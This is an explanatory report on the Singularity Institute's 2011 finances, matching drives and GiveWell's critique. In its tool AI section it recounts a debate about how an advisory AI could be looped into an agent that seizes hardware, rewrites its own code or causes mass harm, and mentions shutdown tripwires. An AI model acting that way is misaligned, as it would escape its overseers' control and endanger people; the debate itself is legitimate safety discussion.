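# The Singularity Institute in 2011: fundraising, transparency and outside scrutiny

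## What was the Singularity Institute, and what did its accounts show?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its archived pages from earlier years now carry that name. In 2011 it ran on less than a million dollars, most of it from donors. That year, people outside the institute began to publicly ask what the money bought.

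The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its mission as making sure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". The institute reasoned that once machines were better than people at designing AI, they could improve themselves repeatedly and might become vastly more capable in a short time. Whether that went well would depend on the goals they started with and whether those goals stayed the same as the machines changed themselves. The institute called a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity, and stay that way, a "Friendly AI", and it wanted to work out the theory before anyone could build one.

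In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities and publishes its reasoning. His notes list what the staff were working on. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of muddled research in fields such as nutrition. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, and Amy Willey was chief operating officer. Murray ran the Fellows program, which brought promising people to live and work with the staff for a few months. He said it had almost paid for itself in donations.

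The institute reached most of its audience through two other activities. The Singularity Summit, an annual conference it started in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, drew about 1,000 people. LessWrong, the discussion site on rationality and AI that the institute maintained, had over 100,000 unique visitors a month by the institute's count. Most of the argument about the institute's finances took place there.

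The leadership changed before the end of the year. Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. Vassar, president since 2009 according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, left to launch a personalized-medicine company; he kept his title but gave up his salary. Luke Muehlhauser says in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), the first of a series of monthly reports, that he became executive director in November. He had first contacted the institute nine months earlier and had joined as an unpaid visiting fellow. Asked in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* whether his quick rise might look bad, Muehlhauser answered that you did not have to "pay your dues" there. Yudkowsky later said he had known that he lacked the ability to run the organization, and that the people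 he had hoped would run it had not managed to either.

### What the institute said it had, and what it filed

In the February interview, the institute put its spending at around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The Fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, mostly for room and board, with some fellows receiving a stipend of $1,500 a month. Those items add up to roughly $406,000 a year, so the total is plausible. The institute's income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel.

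Willey afterwards emailed Karnofsky a firmer figure for 2009 gross receipts, $631,794, and said those for 2010 would be higher. Karnofsky added her email as a comment and did not change the other figures, because both sides had agreed to publish the notes as rough estimates.

Anyone can check the institute's finances in its tax returns. US charities file a public return, Form 990, every year, listing their income, spending and officers' pay. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organization's database of these returns, gives the main figures for 2010 and 2011.

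| | Told to GiveWell, February 2011 | 2010 return | 2011 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $500,000–700,000 | $914,898 | $946,356 |
| Donations | – | $756,002 | $664,211 |
| Program income | – | $158,891 | $282,134 |
| Total spending | about $500,000 | $644,669 | $955,744 |
| Officers' pay | – | $201,200 | $293,547 |
| Surplus or deficit | – | +$270,229 | −$9,388 |
| Net assets at year end | – | $439,831 | $430,443 |

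The 2010 return shows much higher income and spending than the estimates, which made the institute look poorer than it was. The Summit probably explains a good part of the difference. A return counts the conference's full income and costs, but someone who thinks of the Summit as roughly paying for itself, as the institute did, could easily leave out both. Subtracting the $158,891 of program income from both totals lowers 2010 spending to about $486,000, very close to what Karnofsky heard, but lowers income only to $756,000, still above the quoted range. The remaining difference may be because "the last year" in a February conversation need not mean the calendar year, or because Murray ran the Fellows program and not the books.

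On the figures given to GiveWell, Thiel supplied between 36 and 50 percent of the institute's income. But his $250,000 gift equals only 27 percent of the total income on the 2010 return, and a third of the donations. The surplus that year was slightly larger than his gift, so if the whole gift fell within 2010, the institute could just about have covered its costs without him, though it would have added almost nothing to its reserves. Those reserves stopped growing in 2011, when spending rose by 48 percent and donations fell by 12 percent. Only higher program income kept the year close to balance.

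On December 11, 2011, the institute told its supporters that it had roughly $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of about $350,000 for seven staff. It said this was almost enough to last through the next year without adding researchers. The return for 2011 lists total assets of $439,304 at the end of December. Rounding and three weeks of bills could explain the difference, since the institute spent about $80,000 a month on average.

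The comparison with payroll is more misleading. Half a million dollars would have paid salaries for seventeen months, but it would have covered all of the institute's spending at the 2011 rate for only about six. If the Summit and other programs are left out, on the assumption that they cost what they brought in, the money would have lasted about nine months. The *Strategic Plan* describes the problem more openly, citing "recurring cash-flow pinches" from making payroll and renting event spaces, and proposes lines of credit to cover them.

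The Summit was also an important place to meet donors. In the same December statement, the institute said the 2011 event had raised over $300,000. A third came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, a third from other donors during or just after the conference, and a third from ticket sales. Ticket sales of about $100,000 are far short of the $282,134 of program income in the return. Sponsorships and fees for other programs might account for the difference, or the institute may have counted ticket sales net of costs. Tallinn's gift equaled about 15 percent of the year's donations. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists both him and the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000.

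### A reader goes through the returns

Brandon Reinhart was a LessWrong reader who had never given to the institute and had no connection with it. He had pledged to pay for someone's place at its rationality "mini-boot camp" and was considering giving more. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on the site, had suggested that people read charities' tax filings for themselves, so Reinhart downloaded the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009 and put them in a spreadsheet. He posted a draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), on April 25 and asked readers to find mistakes. The corrected version is *SIAI - An Examination* (2011).

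Reinhart had expected an organization that lost money, a Summit that lost money, a broad base of small donors, and a salary of about $70,000 for Yudkowsky. "I was off base on all counts," he wrote. The institute had run a surplus every year except 2008, when it seemed to be spending what it had saved in 2007. Its money came mainly from a handful of people. In 2007, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr. $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's public support. Reinhart thought the base was widening, but he warned in the draft that losing any major donor would force the institute to cut services.

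The Summit surprised him most. It had been free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and take sponsors, and its income had since kept pace with its costs. The draft describes the Summit as "roughly breaking even", but the final version reports a surplus for 2010. He did not yet have the 2010 return, so he presumably learned of the surplus from people at the institute, whom he had consulted on other points. How well the Summit did financially depends on whether its costs included staff time. Willey, whose salary was around $50,000, spent all of December 2011 preparing the next one.

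Reinhart found two errors in the filings. The closing balance for 2004 is off by less than five dollars (he gives the gap as $4.86, although the two balances he quotes differ by $4.65). The second error looks more serious. The 2006 return opens with $95,105 where the previous year's figures imply $165,284, which leaves $70,179 unexplained. Reinhart noticed that the 2005 return lists about $72,000 of program costs in a separate section, and concluded that whoever prepared it had failed to carry all of them into the main accounts. Later balances are consistent, so he did not think any money was missing. His conclusions seem right, but they are an outsider's reconstruction. The institute had no independent check of its accounts to cite, and in August 2011 it was still only planning to publish audited ones. The accountants' reports that MIRI now publishes start with a review of 2012, and the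 first full audit covers 2016.

Reinhart's own first draft contained a larger mistake than either of these. The 2009 return lists Yudkowsky's pay as $95,550. Under the institute's accomplishments, it also lists $83,934 beside an entry on his finishing the essays. Reinhart added the two figures, and for a few hours LessWrong readers believed that Yudkowsky had made about $180,000. One donor called it "the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI". Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal salary. Reinhart corrected the figure the same day and apologized.

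Yudkowsky said even $95,550 was too high because the payroll company had booked his January 2010 pay in 2009. He thought $84,000 sounded right. Thirteen months at that rate comes to $91,000, so the extra month accounts for $7,000 of the $11,550 difference.

The argument continued after the correction. Reinhart had defended the salary by saying that Yudkowsky could earn more as a software developer. Several readers objected that nobody had tested this, and one proposed employing him half time at half pay to see what an outside employer would pay him. Others pointed out that the institute was not paying him to write ordinary software, so a programmer's wage was a poor guide to whether he was overpaid or underpaid. One suggested comparing him with philosophers, writers, teachers and fundraisers instead. A critic who joined the thread later thought that a man who asked others to give up income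 to save the world should accept less himself, or move somewhere cheaper than the San Francisco Bay Area.

Yudkowsky answered that he was "on the critical path for our organizational mission", and that a smaller income would take up time and energy better spent on the work. He also said that what he did with his salary was his own business and that he would not let other people vote on it. His argument holds only if the work was as important as he believed, and a tax return cannot show whether it was.

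Reinhart ended up in favor of the institute. He called its use of money "highly efficient" and praised it for adding programs while officers' pay fell from its 2006 peak. (The fall did not last: officers' pay rose by 46 percent between 2010 and 2011, roughly in line with total spending.) He advised the institute to

- consider moving to a cheaper part of the world;
- build up its savings, ideally to a full year's costs;
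- itemize its program spending in more detail than the law requires;
- tell supporters from time to time what Yudkowsky and the other researchers were working on.

Reinhart also acknowledged that "tax documents can only tell us so much" and listed what a donor would still need to find out: whether the institute was doing research in the areas it had named, what it would do with extra money, and how anyone could verify the value of its core work in later years. One reader thanked him but said they would rather have seen more on whether the spending was useful. Reinhart decided to donate more than he had originally pledged, and his later comments on LessWrong show that he was still giving after the institute changed its name.

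### The theft

The 2009 return also records a theft of $118,803, or 22 percent of that year's budget of $541,080. In the return, the institute attributed the loss to misappropriation by a contractor and said it had filed suit to recover the money. Based on figures in its 2010 return, the institute seems to have started 2010 with net assets of about $170,000, so the loss equaled about 70 percent of what it had left.

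Vassar had told at least some supporters at the time. One recipient remembered a December 2009 email in which he said that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, that pending legal action limited what he could say, and that anyone with questions could write to him. Other readers seem to have first heard of the theft from Reinhart, sixteen months later. One of them found a police notice of an arrest that December on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy. The notice put the loss at $51,000, less than half the figure in the return, and the reader guessed that the institute had found more missing as it went through its records.

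Some LessWrong readers wanted much more than this. One asked for the police report and the contractor's contract, and suspected the institute of "suppressing information simply because it is embarrassing". This reader also thought the loss reflected on the institute's judgment, since an organization that offered to teach clearer thinking and guard humanity against an exotic danger had failed to guard its own bank account. Another worried that people who could lose money this way could also lose dangerous research. In reply, this reader was told that Yudkowsky's AI work was kept separate, and that people more often accused him of being too secretive about it than not secretive enough. Commenters who knew the institute's affairs explained that it had pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others, and that the case was still going on. An ongoing prosecution is a fair reason to withhold a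 contract or a name, but a weaker reason not to post a short statement on the institute's website.

The commenters said more about the controls. The contractor had needed access to the accounts, and one commenter conceded that the checks on that access "were not sufficient". By spring 2011 only the president and the chief operating officer were thought to have full access. Board members could view the accounts online at any time, and they reviewed transactions at their monthly meetings. Most of the board had changed, and it now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. This was probably an improvement, because donors have good reason to check the bank statements. It also gave the institute's largest supporters a majority of the seats, and the *Strategic Plan* that August set a goal of five independent board members.

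The theft came up again in May 2012, in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique posted on LessWrong. He thought that such a large loss in such a small organization represented "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He had still seen no statement authorized by the institute that properly explained what had happened or where the case stood. Muehlhauser replied in the comments. He said the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. He gave much of the credit for the repairs to Willey, whom the institute had hired in December 2009, the month of the arrest. He also reported that the institute had won stipulated judgments (court orders on terms agreed by the parties) for much of the stolen money and had upcoming court dates to seek the rest.

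## How did the matching drives work, and what did they raise?

In a matching drive, a few backers pledge money to a charity before it appeals to the public. The charity then announces that, until a deadline, the backers will match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, up to the amount pledged. If the backers pledge $125,000, the charity can receive as much as $250,000. If other donors give only $80,000, the backers owe $80,000 and can keep the other $45,000.

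The institute had run matching drives before. Razib Khan's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* (2010) relayed a last-day appeal for a $100,000 match that was still $11,840 short. The institute, now called MIRI, still runs them. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its December 2025 fundraiser raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

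Three appeals fell wholly or partly in 2011. The institute advertised the first two as matching drives, but the third probably had no match.

| | Tallinn-Evans challenge | Summer challenge | Winter drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 21, 2010 | July 22, 2011 | December 27, 2011 |
| Deadline | January 20, 2011 | August 31, 2011 | January 20, 2012, later February 20 |
| Sought from donors | $125,000 | $125,000 | $100,000 |
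| Match offered | $125,000 from two backers | $125,000 from nineteen backers | none mentioned |
| Total raised | $250,000 | $250,000 | "much more than" $100,000 |

Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans backed the first drive. Evans was a long-time donor who ran a mobile-app startup called Quinly. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), the institute said it would use the money for research, the Summit and public education. It reported success on deadline day, in MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011), and set the $250,000 aside for its 2011 operations. In LessWrong's thread on the drive, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, one reader estimated that commenters there had given about $6,700 of the first $8,500. Another had sent $2,700, the entire balance of a bank account, and explained that other savings, a secure job and family would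 cover an emergency.

The summer drive had many more backers. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists nineteen, counting one couple as a single backer. They include Evans again, Rob Zahra and Brian Cartmell (both among the largest donors of 2007), the startup Quixey, and Louie Helm, who was the institute's director of development by December. Quixey's chief executive, Tomer Kagan, joined the institute's board in December, and another backer, Kevin Fischer, joined in January. The institute asked for money for its research program and the coming Summit.

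Donors used up the summer match near midnight on August 29, two days early, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). In the LessWrong thread *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011), one donor remembered the total being less than $30,000 about two weeks earlier. If that is right, three-quarters of the money came in the last two weeks. Another reader wondered whether the increase had followed an announcement by Yudkowsky about when he would post new chapters of his Harry Potter fan fiction.

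These totals exceed the $664,211 in donations shown in the accounts for 2011. The two matched drives come to $500,000, gifts at the Summit to about $200,000, and the first few days of the winter drive to about $20,000. Together that is about $56,000 more than the accounts show, without counting anything from Thiel or regular monthly donors. The most likely explanation is that the institute received part of the Tallinn-Evans money in the last days of 2010, though it may also have counted some gifts toward more than one total.

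### The winter drive

The third appeal had a lower target and took longer. In *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011), MIRI asked for $100,000 to fund a website redesign, new research papers and a bigger Summit in San Francisco. Louie Helm copied the appeal to LessWrong in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, while donors could still claim a tax deduction for 2011. By the December progress report, MIRI had raised over $40,000. In early February it was still about $30,000 short, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). That report gives the deadline as February 20 but doesn't mention that this was a month later than the original date.

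The drive raised "much more than our target of $100,000," the institute announced in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), which it posted on MIRI's blog on March 3. It gave no exact figure.

The announcement, Helm's copy and the three progress reports don't mention a match or any backers. A match would have been worth advertising, especially when the drive was behind schedule. The institute did advertise one the following winter, when *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) listed $115,000 from eight backers. So donors to the 2011 winter drive almost certainly gave the whole sum themselves.

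One donor who replied to Helm thought the appeal undersold what a gift could do. The first plan it listed was the next Summit, but the donor knew the Summit generally broke even or made a little money, so an extra dollar would "not make or break" it. The second was the new website, which the donor thought was probably important but hardly exciting. The donor wanted a full argument that the institute was the best use of someone's charity dollars, including what the researchers were doing and why, and drafted one. The institute replied that the draft was good enough to edit if it decided to use it.

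The criticism mattered because Muehlhauser was citing the same list as the most up-to-date account of the institute's plans for new money. He did so when another commenter complained that the institute had told GiveWell it had no immediate plans of that kind. But five of the list's six items had already appeared in the July appeal: the website, a document on open research problems, more research associates, a paper on existential risk as a cause for donors, and a search for new sources of funding. The sixth was the Summit, in a new city. Work on the first two had begun, but the list gave no costs, so donors could not tell what another $1,000 would pay for.

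### Why small gifts mattered

The institute also needed small gifts for a legal reason. Under the public support test, a US charity that lives on donations must generally get at least a third of its support from the general public over a five-year period, according to the IRS page *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. A charity that falls below a third can still qualify with 10 percent if other facts show that it is a genuine public charity.

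Large gifts do little to help a charity pass the public support test. A person's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support over the five years, according to The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not for profits*. Anything above that limit still counts toward the total, so it lowers the public share.

Suppose a charity receives $2 million over five years, including $250,000 from one person. Two percent of $2 million is $40,000, so $40,000 of that gift counts as public support and $210,000 does not. If 250 people had given $1,000 each instead, the whole $250,000 would count. For one-third of the money to count as public support, the charity needs about $65,000 in small gifts alongside the large one. The gifts would then total $315,000, of which $105,000 is public support. At that ratio, the charity can accept nearly four dollars from the large donor for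 each dollar it receives in small gifts.

The institute told potential donors that it was running short of public support. For a charity in that position, a small gift can make it possible to accept a larger one, whatever the backers of a matching drive intend. The risk of losing public charity status was less immediate than it might sound, because a charity that passes the public support test one year keeps that status through the next. If it then fails, it becomes a private foundation, which faces stricter rules.

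The institute described an outdated four-year test when it explained this to donors. The draft of the IRS's *2008 Schedule A (Form 990 or 990-EZ) Instructions* (2008) had replaced the four years before the current year with a five-year period that includes the current year.

The summer drive probably helped more with this test than the Tallinn-Evans challenge did. If the backers had split the summer match equally, each would have given about $6,600, which would count in full for anyone who had given little else. But the cap applies to everything a person gives over the five years. Zahra gave $123,000 in 2007, which would count in full only at a charity with more than $6 million in support. The institute had far less, so his share of the summer match added almost nothing to its public support.

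### Did a match double anyone's gift?

In its July appeal, the institute described the drive as a chance to "double your impact". That is true only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money. If a backer was going to give $5,000 anyway, a donor's $100 adds only $100 to the institute's funds.

LessWrong readers questioned the match immediately. One doubted that some twenty regular donors had spare money they would give only if others gave too, and asked whether they had all agreed to spend it on a giant party otherwise. Guy Srinivasan, a backer who had pledged $1,100, about 1 percent of the match, replied that if the drive reached only 80 percent of its goal, he would give 80 percent of his pledge and spend the rest on a party. But he called the plan non-binding and admitted that he had had a somewhat different one before the question came up.

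Most of the other backers' money would probably have reached the institute anyway. In his endorsement for the first appeal, Tallinn said that the importance of the institute's work "cannot be overestimated", so he seems unlikely to have withheld a gift because strangers had not given enough. He gave again at the Summit that October, when the institute mentioned no match. Evans, Zahra and Cartmell were all established donors. Both drives reached their ceilings, so no backer had to decide whether to keep the unclaimed part of a pledge.

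Some smaller donors also seem to have changed only the timing of their gifts. One person in the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* thread had just made an annual donation and promised to make the next year's before January 20 so that it would qualify for matching.

GiveWell explained that December why it would not run matching drives, in GiveWell's *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*. It had donors planning six-figure gifts who would almost certainly have agreed to call them a match, but it thought this would be dishonest because they were going to give anyway. It guessed that most matching was of this "illusory" kind. It allowed for two exceptions:

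- **Coordination matching:** a project needs a fixed sum, and a large funder will pay part of it only if others pay the rest. GiveWell thought this was rare. The institute's matched drives do not fit the description well, since they raised money for its general operations.
- **Influence matching:** a backer really will withhold money unless others give, in order to steer them toward a favorite charity. A donor's dollar then does bring in a second one, but it may have gone to a worse charity, and it rewards backers for attaching conditions to gifts they might have made freely.

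Srinivasan described his party plan in the comments there and wondered whether it was "somewhat like extortion". Karnofsky thought it was, and argued that if enough donors refused to be swayed, backers would have no reason to make the threat and would simply give. Another commenter, Vipul Naik, saw nothing wrong with influence matching, because the backer pays for the influence. He compared it to a supplier offering a charity half-price goods. Karnofsky accepted the comparison but thought the long-run damage to incentives might outweigh the extra money.

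Offering to match donations does raise more money. The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested this in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007) by sending letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American political nonprofit. A third received an ordinary appeal, and the rest were offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. The offer raised the share of people who gave from about 1.8 to 2.2 percent, and the income per letter by 19 percent. The larger matches did no better than one-to-one, which would be surprising if donors were calculating what their gift would buy.

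If matching increased donations to the institute's drives by the same 19 percent, donors would have given about $105,000 to each drive without a match, instead of $125,000. This estimate is rough at best, because LessWrong readers publicly criticized such offers. One complained that the summer appeal created an artificial sense of urgency, but still donated.

The best argument for matching came from a reply in the Tallinn-Evans thread. If two people each value a dollar in the institute's hands as much as 60 cents to spend on themselves, neither will give alone. But if each gives a dollar only on condition that the other does, the institute gains two dollars, which each donor values at $1.20. Both now prefer to give, and the institute gets money it would not otherwise have had. They cannot both take credit for the full two dollars, but neither has misled the other.

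This works for people who care about the institute but not quite enough to give alone. Some of the nineteen summer backers may have been like that, though Tallinn almost certainly was not. *Participating in Donation Matching* makes a looser case, treating a match as a way of inviting others to join in, as long as the organizers answer honestly if asked whether the money would have gone to the charity anyway.

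Donors who wanted a real match could often get one from their employer. Google and Microsoft matched their staff's gifts to almost any US charity, and some of the institute's donors used these schemes. *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* recommends taking a match seriously only when it is open to any charity in this way.

In 2020, GiveWell decided to run regular matching drives. It planned to check backers' past giving, accept only money they would not otherwise have donated, and return any money that other donors did not match. The institute gave its donors no such assurances in 2011. Six of the eight backers it named the following winter had also backed the summer drive.

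## What did GiveWell ask in 2011, and what did it conclude?

Karnofsky had doubts about the institute before 2011. Readers kept asking what GiveWell thought of it, and he answered briefly in June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought advanced AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He knew the institute only from reading LessWrong and a related blog and talking to Vassar, so he planned to attend the next Summit and was open to changing his mind.

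In the comments that August, he said he was bothered that the arguments for charities working to prevent human extinction seemed like they would be equally persuasive whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. He had more faith in projects that expected visible results within a few years, because they could be corrected based on what actually happened.

### The February interview

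When Karnofsky interviewed Murray and others in February 2011, he asked whether substantially more money would let the institute do substantially more. Charity evaluators call this capacity "room for more funding", and a charity can do excellent work without having it.

According to Karnofsky's notes, the institute said it had no immediate plans for more funding. Vassar's expert panel needed money but might operate separately, and the staff were thinking about better living and working space. They also wanted a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. Once they had the right team and the right theory, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year.

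Karnofsky took this to mean that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He still wondered whether to tell existing donors that it was a "hold", meaning that they should continue but nobody new should start, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give. He did not choose in the interview, though the reasons he gave favored "sell".

Karnofsky accepted more of the institute's case than most outsiders did. He agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity, and that building a Friendly AI first would be astronomically good. But he doubted that the institute's work would help. He knew little about AI research, so he looked at how people with more expertise reacted. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute, and the ones he knew personally shared his doubts. The institute's side named Thiel and Tallinn as supporters. They said Tallinn had spent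 several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might help change his mind.

He also wanted to see "impressive" achievements, things many people had tried and few had managed, such as patents, publications and commercial inventions. He thought that the mission did not strictly require any of these, but that people with rare insight ought to be able to produce some, and that trying would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions. The institute's side thought this was fair. They were trying to publish in academic journals, and they blamed changes of direction for the lack of earlier successes. Yudkowsky, for example, had begun designing a programming language called Flare but dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem.

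Karnofsky and the institute disagreed about commercial products. The institute worried that publishing general knowledge about AGI would help someone build a dangerous one first. Karnofsky thought it could stick to harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. Translation was less harmless than it seemed. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation. The institute's caution was therefore reasonable, but it left outsiders with one fewer way to judge the team.

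In *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one LessWrong reader was surprised that nobody had addressed Karnofsky's main point, that nothing the institute did looked impressive from outside even if you accepted its premises. Another defended the lack of a spending plan, arguing that the institute needed money to hire the right people as they came along and could not expand the way a health program can. A third found this plausible but wanted evidence, such as what past fellows had accomplished and whom the institute would hire if it could afford to.

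### What Tallinn thought the money was for

Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone on May 10. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email until June 24, and published the emails with an edited version of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

Tallinn said he had limited knowledge of the institute's research. He valued it mostly for pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which many developers he talked to had not considered. He now wanted it to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he felt like someone with a terminal disease, because he put his chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He thought starting too early was much better than doing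 nothing.

Tallinn also thought the institute seemed to "have enough funding for what they're doing now". This view, from one of the institute's largest donors, supports the answer Karnofsky had heard in February. Tallinn thought more money could be used to expand the search for solutions, but that the institute still had to work out how to do that.

Amodei doubted that anyone understood the problem well enough to work on it. He thought companies such as Google or Facebook might make discoveries within a few years that changed how everyone thought about intelligent systems. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one that looked nothing like they expected, and that the steps they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. He found the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they would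 probably not apply to what happened. Tallinn thought the burden of proof was on the skeptics, because human intelligence had already transformed the planet and a much greater intelligence would surely do so again.

### The tool AI argument

Karnofsky had a more specific objection. The institute was preparing for an AI that would act on the world and rewrite its own code. He asked why anyone would build that if they could build one that only gave advice. His model was Google Maps, which works out a route but does not drive the car. He called the design "Google Maps AGI" in the emails, and later "tool AI". On May 18 he wrote it out as a short program:

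1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Go through a fixed list of possible actions and use a fixed set of data to predict what each would lead to.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, with a display that lets the user explore its consequences.

The user could then change the request and run the program again. Only the prediction in step 2 would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky expected developers to achieve this by working out how humans make predictions and running the same method on better hardware. The program would have no step for acquiring more computers or editing code. If the best action were to build a better AI, the program would only recommend it.

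Tallinn had not considered such a system before. He thought there were three possibilities:

- **It cannot improve itself.** The system is no better than its developers at predicting what changes to its code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought such a system would not really be more powerful than they were.
- **It can improve itself, and does.** This is the runaway process that the institute feared.
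- **It could improve itself but does not**, either because it has no drive to or because something prevents it. Karnofsky's tool belongs here.

Tallinn thought a tool like this would be unstable, because anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program. This program would query the tool for the best action, carry it out and repeat. For example, it might repeatedly query the tool for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. It might also request improvements to the tool's own code and install them, starting the runaway process. Competition would encourage developers to add such a loop, since a tool is idle while it waits for a person.

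Karnofsky agreed that the loop would probably work but doubted that people would use it recklessly. In his experience, people let software act for them only once they were very confident it was safe. He thought someone greedy would ask the tool for superweapons and keep control, rather than release an AI that might turn on its owner. Both men thought the tool would be dangerous, but Karnofsky thought the danger came from bad users, who would ignore any theory of Friendly AI. Tallinn thought the institute's work would make it more likely that careful people built the first powerful system.

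They also disagreed about whether step 2 was safe. Tallinn asked what would stop the tool from doing damage, perhaps by taking over more hardware, while it worked on a very hard question. He called the prediction function a "rug" that Karnofsky had swept the problems under. Karnofsky replied that people can imagine an action without performing it, and that computers already evaluate complex formulas without interfering in the world.

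A reader of LessWrong's *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* found a gap in that reply. A tool facing a new kind of problem may have to write and run new code, and something must then limit what that code does. Another argued that the tool would choose between answers by predicting what would happen if it gave each one, which would already make it an agent. That would be true of a program that scored its own reports, but Karnofsky's tool scores the actions it might recommend.

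By 2026, developers had built AI systems of both kinds. Language models work as assistants, which answer questions and leave the user to act, and as agents, which browse the web, run code and send messages. Many agents use a loop much like Tallinn's, in which a program prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. Tallinn was closer to right about what people would do. But developers trained these models on vast amounts of data without first working out how humans make predictions, so the models are not quite the tool Karnofsky imagined.

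### How many things had to be true?

On June 24, Tallinn summarized what he thought Karnofsky had to believe. Barring disasters such as nuclear war, there had to be at least a 99 percent chance that three conditions would all hold: the first AGI would be a tool, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10 percent chance simply because it had so many parts, and probably less than 1 percent after considering other evidence.

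If each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. For the combined chance to reach 99 percent, each condition would need a chance of about 99.7 percent. Tallinn's limit of 10 percent corresponds to about 46 percent for each condition.

Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough for now. He thought it most likely that more specialized AI would make the institute's work obsolete before AGI arrived, for instance by doing the same research far better. He saw another strong possibility that the whole way of thinking was wrong and the conversation would seem silly in 50 years. He gave most of the remaining probability to tool AI. He also noted that you can make any prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. He thought the institute's usefulness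 was what depended on too many questionable assumptions.

Tallinn's arithmetic is correct, but Karnofsky's doubts did not depend on being 99 percent sure about tools. Suppose he put 80 percent on his other two possibilities and, within the remaining 20 percent, accepted Tallinn's figure of 10 percent for a safe tool. The institute's work could then matter in at most 18 percent of cases. Given the stakes, that would be plenty for Tallinn, but Karnofsky would still want to know whether this team could do the work.

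### Pascal's Mugging

Some people had told Karnofsky that the team hardly mattered because, with all of humanity at stake, even a minuscule chance of success made the institute worth supporting. In the February interview, he rejected this argument as "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. If you multiply the harm by any fixed probability, however tiny, the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to make paying look worthwhile. The institute's representatives agreed with Karnofsky and said that the institute did not use the argument, though others might use it on its behalf.

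Yudkowsky was just as firm in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, the LessWrong discussion of a post by Karnofsky that August. He had repeatedly told colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities of large effects, and thought anyone who could not argue for at least a medium probability should not bother. He believed smarter-than-human AI was very likely to have an enormous effect. But as one reader pointed out, this is different from the institute's chance of success, for which he gave no figure.

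In 2010 Karnofsky had said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. But he could not put the institute's chance of success above any threshold. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that you can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above, say, one in a million. Karnofsky accepted that anyone confident that the institute's chance was above 0.01 percent should reach a different conclusion from his.

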